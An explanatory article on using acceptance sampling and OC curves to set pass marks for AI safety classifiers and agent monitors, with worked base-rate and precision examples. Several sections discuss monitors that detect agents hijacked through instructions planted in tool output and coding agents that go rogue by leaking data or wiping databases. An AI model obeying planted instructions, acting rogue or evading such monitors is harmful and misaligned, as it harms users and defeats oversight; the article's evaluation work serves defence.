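# Setting pass-fail thresholds for AI safety classifiers with acceptance sampling

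## What acceptance sampling is and how it applies to a classifier

Acceptance sampling is a method from industrial statistics for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods by testing a random sample. An inspector tests a fixed number of items and accepts the batch if the number of defective ones does not exceed a preset limit. The method began in telephone manufacturing in the 1920s and spread through munitions work in the Second World War. It also suits software that sorts cases into classes, including AI safety classifiers, which check an AI model's inputs or outputs and flag harmful content.

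Anyone who deploys such a classifier has to decide whether it is good enough. Often they run it on a set of test cases and compare the result with a cutoff such as 95%. But the result depends partly on luck in which cases were sampled, so a bad classifier sometimes passes and a good one sometimes fails. Acceptance sampling specifies the probability of each mistake before the test begins.

### Safety classifiers and their errors

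A safety classifier marks an AI model's input, output or action as harmful or not. Developers also call these classifiers monitors, guards or guardrails. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes Anthropic's recent two-stage system, in which a probe that uses little compute screens the internal activations of the company's model Claude on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The paper behind it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

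Most classifiers compute a score for each case and flag the case if the score is above a set value, the score threshold. The classifier in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) rates each item in 14 categories and uses the highest rating as its score. Guards built on language models may answer only "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) gets a score from the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word) in such a model's answer.

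A case is harmful or harmless, and the classifier flags it or does not, so each decision has one of four outcomes. Take a chat service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose its classifier misses 5% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. An average day then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 caught (true positives) | 5 missed (false negatives) |
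| Harmless (999,900) | about 1,000 false flags (false positives) | about 998,900 rightly let through (true negatives) |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier does not flag, here 5%. Papers more often report its complement, recall, which is 95%. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags, here 0.1%. Most papers call it the false positive rate. The miss rate and the false-flag rate are each calculated from a single row of the table. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are harmful, 0.01% in this service. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 95 out of about 1,095, or roughly 9%.

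Misses and false flags do different harm. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, links a high miss rate to unsafe content reaching users, and a high false-flag rate to the guard blocking safe content, which annoys the people who wrote it. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, combines both kinds of error, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that it can stay high despite many misses when most cases are harmless. An acceptance test therefore needs a separate limit for each error rate.

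### The score threshold and the pass mark

"Threshold" can mean two different numbers here. The score threshold is part of the classifier and determines whether it flags a given exchange, for example when the score exceeds 0.8. The pass mark is part of the test and determines whether the classifier is certified, for example if it misses at most 5 of 100 harmful cases. Lowering the score threshold to 0.6 makes the classifier catch more harmful exchanges and flag more harmless ones, whereas moving the pass mark changes only the classifier's chance of being certified.

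Developers tend to choose a score threshold that keeps false flags under a set limit. To compare its classifier with others, *Iris Content Guard* uses the lowest threshold at which each model flags no more than 5% of safe items. At the chat service above, 5% would mean about 50,000 false flags a day, and operators of real services want far fewer. Some classifiers are hard to adjust to a stricter limit. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers and gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one. With so few scores in between, there were few useful thresholds to choose from, and under a limit of 1% false flags the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

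The developer has to finish this tuning before the acceptance test starts. Adjusting the score threshold after seeing the test results fits the classifier to those cases, so the error count will make it look better than it is. The effect may be small. *Iris* first chose each threshold on the same items it scored, then repeated the comparison with thresholds chosen on separate conversations, and no model's detection rate changed by more than 1.2 points. Still, a change of even one point can matter, because a pass-fail decision can depend on one error in 100 cases.

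### From telephone parts to an international standard

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Laboratories. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they used probability theory to keep defective lots from the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) dates the central ideas, a tolerance for lots and a consumer's risk, to 1924.

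Acceptance sampling became famous through its use in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so an army that wants to check its bullets can test only a sample. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a chapter in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats this wartime testing as the original application, though by Dodge and Romig's dates the telephone company used the method first. Vandenbemden (2024), in *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*, traces the method from the Army's inspection tables of 1942 and 1943 to MIL-STD-105, a military standard that went through five versions between 1950 and 1989 and was widely used outside the armed forces.

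The Defense Department cancelled MIL-STD-105E in February 1995. The cancellation notice, *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1), MILITARY STANDARD* (EverySpec, 1995), referred buyers to civilian standards such as the American Z1.4. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) confirms that Z1.4 is still current. Its international counterpart is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), came out in January 2026. The new edition no longer prints a performance curve for each test plan but explains how to draw one, so users have to work out how a plan performs themselves.

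### One OC curve in numbers

The simplest sampling plan, written (n, c), is to test n cases and accept the classifier if it makes at most c errors. The number c is called the acceptance number. For example, the rule "the classifier must catch at least 95% of 100 harmful test cases" is the plan (100, 5), where an error is a missed case.

The operating characteristic curve, or OC curve, shows the probability that a plan accepts for each possible value of the true error rate. If the test cases are a random sample and the true miss rate is p, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The chance of passing is

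$$P_{\text{accept}}(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly k misses. For a classifier with a true miss rate of 5%, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 misses are 0.6%, 3.1%, 8.1%, 14.0%, 17.8% and 18.0%, which add up to about 62%. The same sum for other miss rates gives the curve:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
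| 2% | 98% |
| 3% | 92% |
| 4% | 79% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 6% | 44% |
| 7% | 29% |
| 8% | 18% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 12% | 2% |

The chance of passing falls gradually as the miss rate rises, with no sharp drop at the 5% cutoff. A classifier that misses 8% of harmful cases, well outside the standard, still passes 18% of the time, while one that misses 4%, which is better than the standard requires, fails about 21% of the time. At the chat service, the first would miss eight harmful exchanges a day and the second four. The test often misjudges classifiers this close to the cutoff, but it separates a 2% classifier from a 10% one quite well.

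The cutoff also doesn't specify the sample size. In a safety report, "at least 95%" could also mean at most 1 miss in 20 cases, and then the classifier with an 8% miss rate passes about 52% of the time. If it means at most 50 misses in 1,000 cases, that classifier almost never passes.

Requiring a perfect sample does not by itself make a sampling plan reliable. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) works through a plan that samples 25 items from a lot of 500 and accepts the lot only if none are defective. The plan rejects a lot with 1% defective items about 23% of the time and accepts a lot with 10% defective items about 7% of the time. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* attributes the popularity of such plans to the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect lot.

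### Two levels and two risks

Since the curve has no natural break, test designers choose two points on it. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives the usual definitions. The acceptable level (AQL, for acceptable quality level) is an error rate low enough that a product with that rate should nearly always pass. The rejectable level (LTPD, for lot tolerance percent defective) is an error rate high enough that a product with that rate should rarely pass. The producer's risk is the probability that a product exactly at the acceptable level fails, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a product exactly at the rejectable level passes. Dodge and Romig originally measured the producer's risk at the process average instead, which is the defect rate at which the factory normally ran.

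Suppose the parties regard a 2% miss rate as acceptable and 10% as rejectable. On the curve above, the plan (100, 5) then has a producer's risk of about 2% and a consumer's risk of about 6%, which many people would tolerate. If the parties choose 4% and 8% instead, the risks rise to 21% and 18%, which few would tolerate. Whether "95% of 100" is a strict test therefore depends on the two levels the parties choose.

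A single cutoff uses the same number for the acceptable and rejectable levels. A classifier exactly at 5% passes 62% of the time and fails 38% of the time. If 5% is the acceptable level, the producer's risk is 38%. If it is also the rejectable level, the consumer's risk is 62%. The two risks always add up to 100%, so reducing one raises the other. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, found this pattern throughout US defence testing, where programmes tend to state one requirement, with no gap between the two levels. In his example, a system may fail at most 10% of the time, and the testers run 50 trials and allow two failures. This holds the consumer's risk to about 11%, but a vendor whose system fails only 5% of the time, half the allowed rate, has just a 54% chance of passing.

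A rule can name two quality levels and still protect only one side. European law on measuring instruments mentions two levels, 1% and 7% nonconforming. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) explains that the prevailing reading treats both as ceilings on the OC curve, so a plan that fails nearly every good lot would comply. The paper suggests that a fair contract would cap both the producer's and the consumer's risk at 5%. Its sequel, *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021), recasts the rule to protect the producer too, and gives the plan (109, 3) for a very large lot. By the binomial formula, this plan accepts a lot that is 1% nonconforming about 98% of the time and one that is 7% nonconforming just under 5% of the time.

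The test produces a pass-fail decision. Dodge and Romig insisted that the number of defects in the sample is for deciding what the inspector does next, not for estimating the quality of the lot. If a classifier passes with three misses in 100, that result alone doesn't justify quoting its miss rate as 3%.

### The OC curve and the ROC curve

Safety papers often use another curve with nearly the same name, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War to tell enemy objects from noise. It describes a classifier, with the false-flag rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful cases caught on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve corresponds to one setting of the score threshold. As the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier moves up and to the right along the curve because it catches more harmful cases but also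 flags more harmless ones.

The OC curve plots the probability that a test accepts against the true error rate. It depends only on n and c, so it looks the same for a safety classifier, a spam filter or a crate of lamps. Bell Laboratories called it the "probability of acceptance curve". *Statistical Quality Control* traces the present name to the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where a Colonel Zornig suggested it shortly before the war.

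When the developer fixes the score threshold, they choose one point on the ROC curve. That point corresponds to a pair of true error rates, such as 0.1% false flags and 5% misses. Developers test the classifier because nobody knows these rates exactly. The OC curve for misses shows how likely a classifier with a given miss rate, such as 5%, is to pass the test, and a second OC curve does the same for false flags. Better training can improve the ROC curve, while a larger sample, with the acceptance number raised to match, makes the OC curve steeper without improving the classifier.

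### From lots to a stream of decisions

The industrial terms carry over with a few adjustments. The producer is the developer of the classifier. The consumer is whoever relies on it, including the company that runs the chat service, regulators and ultimately the users. The producer and consumer can be part of the same organization. Dodge and Romig allowed for this in factories, where one department could be the producer and the next department along the line the consumer. The same is true of an AI company in which one team trains a classifier and another approves it.

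The unit of production is less obvious, because a classifier does not make objects. The clearest definition is in *Sampling-based conformity assessment* (ISO/DTR 24962), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization. It names AI-based classification systems as an application of acceptance sampling and defines the unit as an object paired with the class that the system assigned to it. A unit conforms if the classification is correct. In the chat service, one unit would be an exchange together with its verdict, "harmful" or "harmless".

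This definition counts a miss and a false flag as the same defect, so the test would measure accuracy. For a safety classifier, treating harmful and harmless cases as separate products, each with its own sampling plan, works better. The defect is then a miss among harmful cases and a false flag among harmless ones.

In a factory, a lot is a set of pieces made under the same conditions and offered for acceptance together. In machine learning, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) uses acceptance sampling to accept or reject labelled datasets, which also have a definite size. The exact model for a finite lot is the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for each item drawn leaving fewer behind. A classifier's lot is a stream of decisions that continues for as long as the system runs, so the binomial distribution is the right model. The two models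 differ little. For a plan that tests 20 items and allows no defects, *Statistical Quality Control* gives a 35.5% chance of accepting a lot of 1,000 with 5% defective items, and 35.8% when the lot is infinite. The protection depends on the absolute size of the sample, so it hardly matters whether the service handles a million or a billion exchanges a day.

The binomial model requires a random sample from a stable stream. Some exchanges are harder to classify than others, but the model still holds if the tester draws at random from the whole mix. If the mix changes or the developer updates the classifier, the stream is in effect a new lot.

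When a lot failed, Dodge and Romig had the inspectors go through all the remaining pieces and replace the defective ones. This step has no counterpart for a classifier, because nobody can correct decisions it has yet to make, so a failed classifier goes back to its developer. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspection never overlooks a defect, and the ISO draft likewise leaves out inspection error. In a classifier test, the inspector is the judge, the person or model whose label counts as the truth. Judges of harmful content make mistakes, so inspection error needs more care here than it got in the factory.

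The document was still a draft in late August 2026, and it will be a technical report, a type of ISO document that provides information and sets no requirements. DIN's *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, the German entry for the project, gives December 2023 as its start. DPS's *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, the entry in the Albanian catalogue, records that ISO received the final text for formal approval on 28 April 2026. Most of the draft concerns Bayesian methods, which take into account what people knew about a product before the test. It matters here mainly because the statisticians responsible for acceptance sampling at ISO regard a classifier as legitimate to sample.

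### Why "Type I error" is ambiguous

The two risks are the probabilities of Type I and Type II errors, but which is which depends on the null hypothesis, the assumption a test starts from. A Type I error is rejecting that assumption when it is true. Factory inspectors assume the lot is good, so their Type I error is failing a good lot, and its probability is the producer's risk. Truett points out that defence testers traditionally assume the system falls short until the data show otherwise, so their Type I error is passing a bad system, and its probability is the consumer's risk.

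Safety testers have good reason to follow the defence tradition, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But then a Type I error of 5% can limit the public's risk of getting a bad classifier in one evaluation report and the developer's risk of having a good classifier fail in another. Writers on classifiers also use "Type I error" for a false flag on a single case, which is neither of these risks. The older names, producer's risk and consumer's risk, identify who bears the loss and keep their meaning whatever the null hypothesis is.

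## Why accuracy misleads when harmful cases are rare

Accuracy is a poor basis for a classifier's pass mark when harm is rare, because it depends almost entirely on how the classifier treats harmless exchanges. At the chat service, 999,900 of the day's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmless, so a classifier that labels every exchange harmless would be 99.99% accurate without catching a single harmful one.

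### Accuracy at the chat service

On an average day, the service's classifier misses 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raises about 1,000 false flags. That makes about 1,005 mistakes in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.90%.

Suppose the service replaces the classifier with a program that flags nothing. The program misses all 100 harmful exchanges but gets everything else right, so its accuracy is 99.99%. If the service chose between the two by accuracy alone, it would switch its classifier off, which is an example of the accuracy paradox.

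The reason is easy to see in a formula. If π is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-flag rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \pi m - (1-\pi) f.$$

With π at 0.0001, the miss rate has a weight of one in ten thousand in the accuracy calculation. If the classifier began missing every harmful exchange while still raising its 1,000 false flags, its accuracy would fall from 99.90% to 99.89%. It would meet a pass mark of 99.8% both before and after the change.

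Developers rarely test on a plain random sample of traffic, because only about one in ten samples of 1,000 exchanges from this service would contain a harmful one. They usually collect harmful cases separately (see the next section) and often make them about half of the test set. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the classifier in our example would catch 950 harmful cases and wrongly flag one harmless case, for an accuracy of 97.5% and a precision of 99.9%. On the live service, the same classifier has an accuracy of 99.90% and a precision of 8.7%. Accuracy is higher and precision much lower only because harmful cases are rarer in live traffic. The classifier catches the same share of harmful cases and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones in both settings.

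Reviewers who relied on the balanced test would expect nearly every flag to be right, but they would find only one harmful exchange in every eleven or twelve flagged. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a false flag, which matter for choosing the error rates later.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful. A flag can arise in two ways. The exchange is harmful and the classifier catches it, which has probability π(1 − m), or the exchange is harmless and the classifier flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − π)f. Precision is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

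$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

For the chat service this is 0.000095 divided by 0.0010949, or 8.7%.

The odds version of the formula separates the classifier from the traffic:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-m}{f}.$$

The left side is the number of correct flags per false one. The last factor depends only on the classifier and here equals 950, so a harmful exchange is 950 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger a flag. That sounds impressive, but harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, which leaves about one correct flag for every ten or eleven false ones. The table keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the prevalence:

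| Prevalence | Precision | False flags per harmful exchange caught | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 97.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 0.01 | 99.4% | 90% |
| 1% | 90.6% | 0.1 | 99.85% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48.7% | 1.1 | 99.90% | 99.90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 10.5 | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 105 | 99.90% | 99.999% |

When prevalence falls below about 1 in 950, precision drops below one half and flagging nothing becomes more accurate than using the classifier. These two thresholds always coincide because, compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag removes one mistake and each false flag adds one.

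An upper limit on precision needs even less information. A classifier cannot catch more harmful exchanges than there are, so its precision is at most the prevalence divided by the share of traffic it flags. The predecessor of Anthropic's two-stage system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. At the chat service, that would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day and a precision of at most 2.6%. With the newer system's refusal rate of 0.05%, the ceiling would be 20%. (The prevalence in Claude's own traffic may be quite different.)

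The mathematics here is well established, but people can rarely check it against real data, because someone who holds only the flagged cases usually cannot tell which flags are false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checks it in finance, using a detector that scans stock-index futures for the price jumps that tend to follow economic announcements. The official calendar showed which detections were real. On the dates of US Federal Reserve meetings, when every candidate was a real announcement, the detector's precision was 100%. On first Fridays of the month, when 82% of candidates were real, it was 91%. On a wider set of business days, when 10.5% were real, it was 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the wider set, about five times the true figure, while Bayes' rule gave 17.7%.

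Bayes' rule also applies to the acceptance test itself. The share of certified classifiers that are good depends on how many bad ones developers submit. The section on what a pass proves covers this problem.

### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

The ROC curve does not change with prevalence, because each axis is calculated from only one class of cases. If a tester uses ten times as many harmless cases of the same kind, the classifier raises about ten times as many false flags, so the false-flag rate stays about the same. Precision falls because it is calculated from both classes, and the number of false flags grows while the number of correct flags does not.

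Papers usually summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that ranks perfectly. Prevalence does not affect the AUROC because each comparison uses one case from each class.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is useful for comparing how well classifiers rank cases, but it covers every false-flag rate from 0% to 100%, and a large service can use only rates of a fraction of a percent. Rates below 0.1% account for a thousandth of the graph, so a classifier could in principle have an AUROC of 0.999 and still catch no harmful cases at a 0.1% false-flag rate.

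An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as mail clients and payment services, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. Detectors read the record of the agent's tool calls and flag suspicious sessions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous cases. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

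The team then ran its own experiment on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions. They set each detector's threshold at the score that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, then tested on 831 hijacked and 825 harmless sessions. One detector, a logistic regression on which tools the agent called and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19.2% of the harmless ones, so its precision on this balanced test set was about 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, the same rates give a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each real one, and at an attack rate of 0.1%, precision falls to 0.4%.

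A second detector, which also read the order of the tool calls, had a modestly higher AUROC of 0.936. It flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions, and its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.238, three times as high as the first detector's. These differences can't be calculated from the two AUROCs alone.

Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. In the test set, 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary harmless sessions and 0.039 with only hard negatives. The mix of harmless sessions can therefore change precision threefold, even with the same detector and attack rate. AgentDrift is synthetic, so the percentages may not hold for real agents, but precision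 will depend on the mix for any detector whose false-flag rate differs between kinds of harmless session.

### Benchmarks that assume a base rate

Some recent benchmarks do report precision at an assumed prevalence. The choice of prevalence then largely determines whether a monitor looks usable.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that go rogue, for example by leaking data or wiping a database. The best of the four monitors in the main comparison, a language model that checks each of the agent's steps, caught 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of 108 clean ones. If 8.1% of all runs were rogue, 60% of the runs it flagged would be rogue, a precision of 0.60, which the paper presents as good enough to be useful. A monitor built on 847 text patterns caught 86.1% of rogue runs but flagged 77.8% of clean ones, so its precision would be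 0.089, compared with 0.081 for picking runs at random.

If 1 run in 1,000 is rogue, the best monitor's precision is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.954}{0.001 \times 0.954 + 0.999 \times 0.056} \approx 0.017,$$

or about 2%. At 1 in 10,000, it raises almost 600 flags for each rogue run that it catches.

A prevalence of 8.1% is probably far too high for ordinary use. The *StepShield* team explains that it had to generate its test runs partly because genuine rogue events in production are too rare for statistics. Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates between 24% and 82%, but those benchmarks put agents in situations meant to bring out failures, so their rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

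*PreAct-Bench* (2026) states its assumption more openly. It tests whether a monitor can predict an agent's unethical act from the agent's innocent-looking early steps. For each monitor, it reports the miss rate and "Precision@π", the precision at a stated prevalence π, set at 8%. To count as informative, a monitor must miss at most 25% of the unethical cases and have a precision of at least 70%. No monitor met both criteria. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9% of the unethical cases but had a precision of 34.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 30.8%.

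In a footnote, the authors acknowledge that 8% is the share of malicious requests from users and that they use it as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models. The proxy may be far off. But because they state it, a reader can put in another number. Rearranging the precision formula shows the highest false-flag rate that still allows a target precision P:

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-m)\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

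If a monitor misses 25% of harmful cases and 8% of all cases are harmful, it can wrongly flag at most 2.8% of harmless cases and still reach a precision of 70%. That limit falls to about 0.03% if 1 in 1,000 cases is harmful, and to about 0.003% if 1 in 10,000 is. A monitor that just met the published standard would have a precision of about 0.3% at the chat service.

This formula also converts a precision target into a limit on the false-flag rate, which an acceptance test can check. If the chat service wants at least half of its flags to be right, and its classifier misses 5% of harmful cases, the false-flag rate must stay below about 0.0095%, or 95 false flags a day. The classifier raises ten times as many.

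### If nobody knows the prevalence

All of this seems to require knowing the prevalence, which nobody knows well for most harms. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same 1 in 10,000 as in the running example, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI warns that these figures may change materially as its methods and users change.

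Rates also differ between topics and over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an assistant distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the domain. In separate user feedback data, Sharma and colleagues saw moderate and severe cases become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not establish why.

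Measuring prevalence with the classifier itself is also unreliable. The running classifier flags about 0.11% of traffic, eleven times the true share of harmful exchanges, so the service has to subtract the false flags, and a small error in the assumed false-flag rate can greatly change the result. If the service believed that rate was 0.105% when it was really 0.100%, it would estimate the prevalence at roughly half its true value.

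An acceptance test therefore cannot certify precision on its own. A certificate of "at least 50% precision" could become false because users behaved better, with no change in the classifier. The test can still certify the miss rate and the false-flag rate, each with its own sampling plan, because neither calculation uses the prevalence. The developer can then report precision over a range of prevalences, as in the table above. For the chat service, precision is about 49% if 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful and about 9% if 1 in 10,000 is. Abbasi's team similarly recommends reporting the precision of agent detectors at several attack rates, such as 1% to 10%.

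Uncertainty about prevalence doesn't affect which of two classifiers has the higher precision, because prevalence multiplies every classifier's result in the odds formula by the same factor. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows this with tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. Their ranking by precision stayed nearly fixed as the assumed prevalence went from 1% to 5%. But at an assumed prevalence of 2%, even the most precise of the independent tools, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only about 16% precision. It also missed more than half of the made-up references, so a ranking by precision cannot replace a limit on misses.

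### When the error rates move too

Certifying the two rates separately works only if they stay the same when the traffic changes. The formula assumes that a change in prevalence brings more or fewer cases of the same kinds, but often the kinds change as well.

Huang and colleagues' data only partly support their claim that the two error rates carry over from one set of candidates to another while precision does not. The false-flag rate was fairly stable, but the detector caught 90% of the announcements on the Federal Reserve's calendar and only about two thirds of those in the other two sets. Their prediction for the wider set of business days was accurate, but it used the catch rate from that set, which a developer would not have known in advance.

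Shifts among harmful cases can be much larger. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, on two kinds of harm. The classifier missed 15% of a curated set of policy violations and 46% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Its false-flag rate rose only from 9% to 10%. If a tester certified the classifier on the first set and the chat service then faced attacks like those in AgentDojo, daily misses would rise from 15 to 46, and monitoring the false-flag rate would not reveal the increase.

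False-flag rates can be just as unstable. Abbasi and colleagues also tried a ready-made monitor that uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift. In *HALLMARK*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references from 2021 to 2023 and 75.9% of those to papers newer than its training data. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved the tested models' false-flag rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

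*StepShield*'s projection has a similar weakness. Its 5.6% false-flag rate comes from clean runs in which the agent had the same task as in a rogue run. Most harmless runs in its larger collection are ordinary ones made independently, and the monitor may flag those more or less often. Even without this problem, the rate would be uncertain because it is based on about six false flags in 108 runs.

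Testers can partly fix this by reporting each rate by kind of case. A service that knows its own mix of cases can then recalculate the overall false-flag rate, which is the average of the rates for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. On AgentDrift, for example, the logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard ones. On a service where only 5% of harmless sessions are hard, its overall false-flag rate would be about 13%, compared with 19% in the test, and its precision at a 2% attack rate would rise from 0.076 to about 0.107. The same recalculation works for misses if the tester reports them by type of attack.

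Recalculation can't correct for kinds of cases that were absent from the test. When Abbasi's team held out one subject area at a time, along with all its tools, the false-flag rate of the logistic regression rose to between 50% and 72%. New kinds of harm are also likely to appear when prevalence changes most, for example when a new attack method spreads and many people try it at once. A table of precision by prevalence would then understate the problem, because it would account for the increase in attacks but not the higher miss rate. A certificate therefore has to list the kinds of harmful and harmless cases in the test, since its two error rates hold only for those.

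## Choosing what to sample

Under a sampling plan, the tester counts errors in n cases. Before drawing the sample, the tester has to decide what one case is, what counts as an error, and which wider set of cases the sample represents. These choices can change the measured error rate far more than random variation between samples does.

### The unit

The running example counts exchanges, each made up of a user's message and the model's answer. A tester could also count single messages, whole sessions or, for an agent, complete runs of many actions. The choice matters most when a system checks small units but acts on large ones. Suppose the chat service closes a session as soon as the classifier flags one exchange in it. If the false-flag rate per exchange is f and false flags occur independently, the chance that a harmless session of k exchanges gets at least one is

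$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

| Units checked in the session | f = 0.1% | f = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4% |
| 50 | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 500 | 39% | 87% |

The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It is the false-flag rate, per action, of a classifier that decides whether the coding agent Claude Code may run a command without asking the user.

The formula probably overstates the problem for real sessions, because false flags tend to cluster. A security researcher's session may set off ten and a session about recipes none. Even so, the rate per session can be far higher than the rate per action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that at Gusto, one of the companies using the feature, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, whether or not the block was correct.

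*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same accumulation when eight language models looked for errors in written solutions to hard physics problems. In one condition, the models judged each solution step by step, and a solution counted as flagged if any step was flagged. Under this rule, DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged about 82% of the solutions that contained no error, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. Despite the extra flags, step-by-step checking missed 42% of the faulty solutions, averaged over the eight models, compared with 38% when the models read each solution whole.

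The best unit to sample is usually the one where the consequence occurs. If a flag closes the session, the false-flag test should count sessions. In Claude Code, a blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. It is stopped only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A single false flag therefore causes one retry, so counting actions is reasonable. Misses should be counted by action when a single command can do the harm, such as deleting a database, and by session when the harm builds up, as when a user extracts dangerous instructions piece by piece.

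Changing the unit also changes the prevalence. Suppose the chat service's sessions average ten exchanges and its 100 harmful exchanges come from 20 sessions with five each. Then 1 session in 5,000 is harmful, compared with 1 exchange in 10,000. The miss rate changes too, because flagging any one of the five harmful exchanges would count as catching the session. The acceptable and rejectable levels therefore have to use the same unit as the test.

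### What counts as an error

A miss sounds like a simple event, but the tester needs a rule for several awkward cases.

A monitor can flag a run too late to prevent harm, as when an agent leaks a file at step 4 and the flag comes at step 15. Felicia and colleagues therefore score early intervention separately from recall in *StepShield*. Their language-model judge scored 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. If the service relies on the monitor to stop harm, the test should set a deadline for flags and count later ones as misses.

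A monitor can also flag the right case for the wrong reason. In the physics experiment, models that read the whole solution flagged about 62% of the faulty solutions but named the first false step in only 26% of all faulty solutions. The miss rate is therefore about 38% under a lenient rule that counts any flag on a faulty solution as a catch, and 74% under a strict rule that also requires the monitor to name the first false step. The lenient rule is adequate if a person reviews every flagged case from scratch, but the strict rule gives a more accurate miss rate if the reviewer checks only the step the monitor names.

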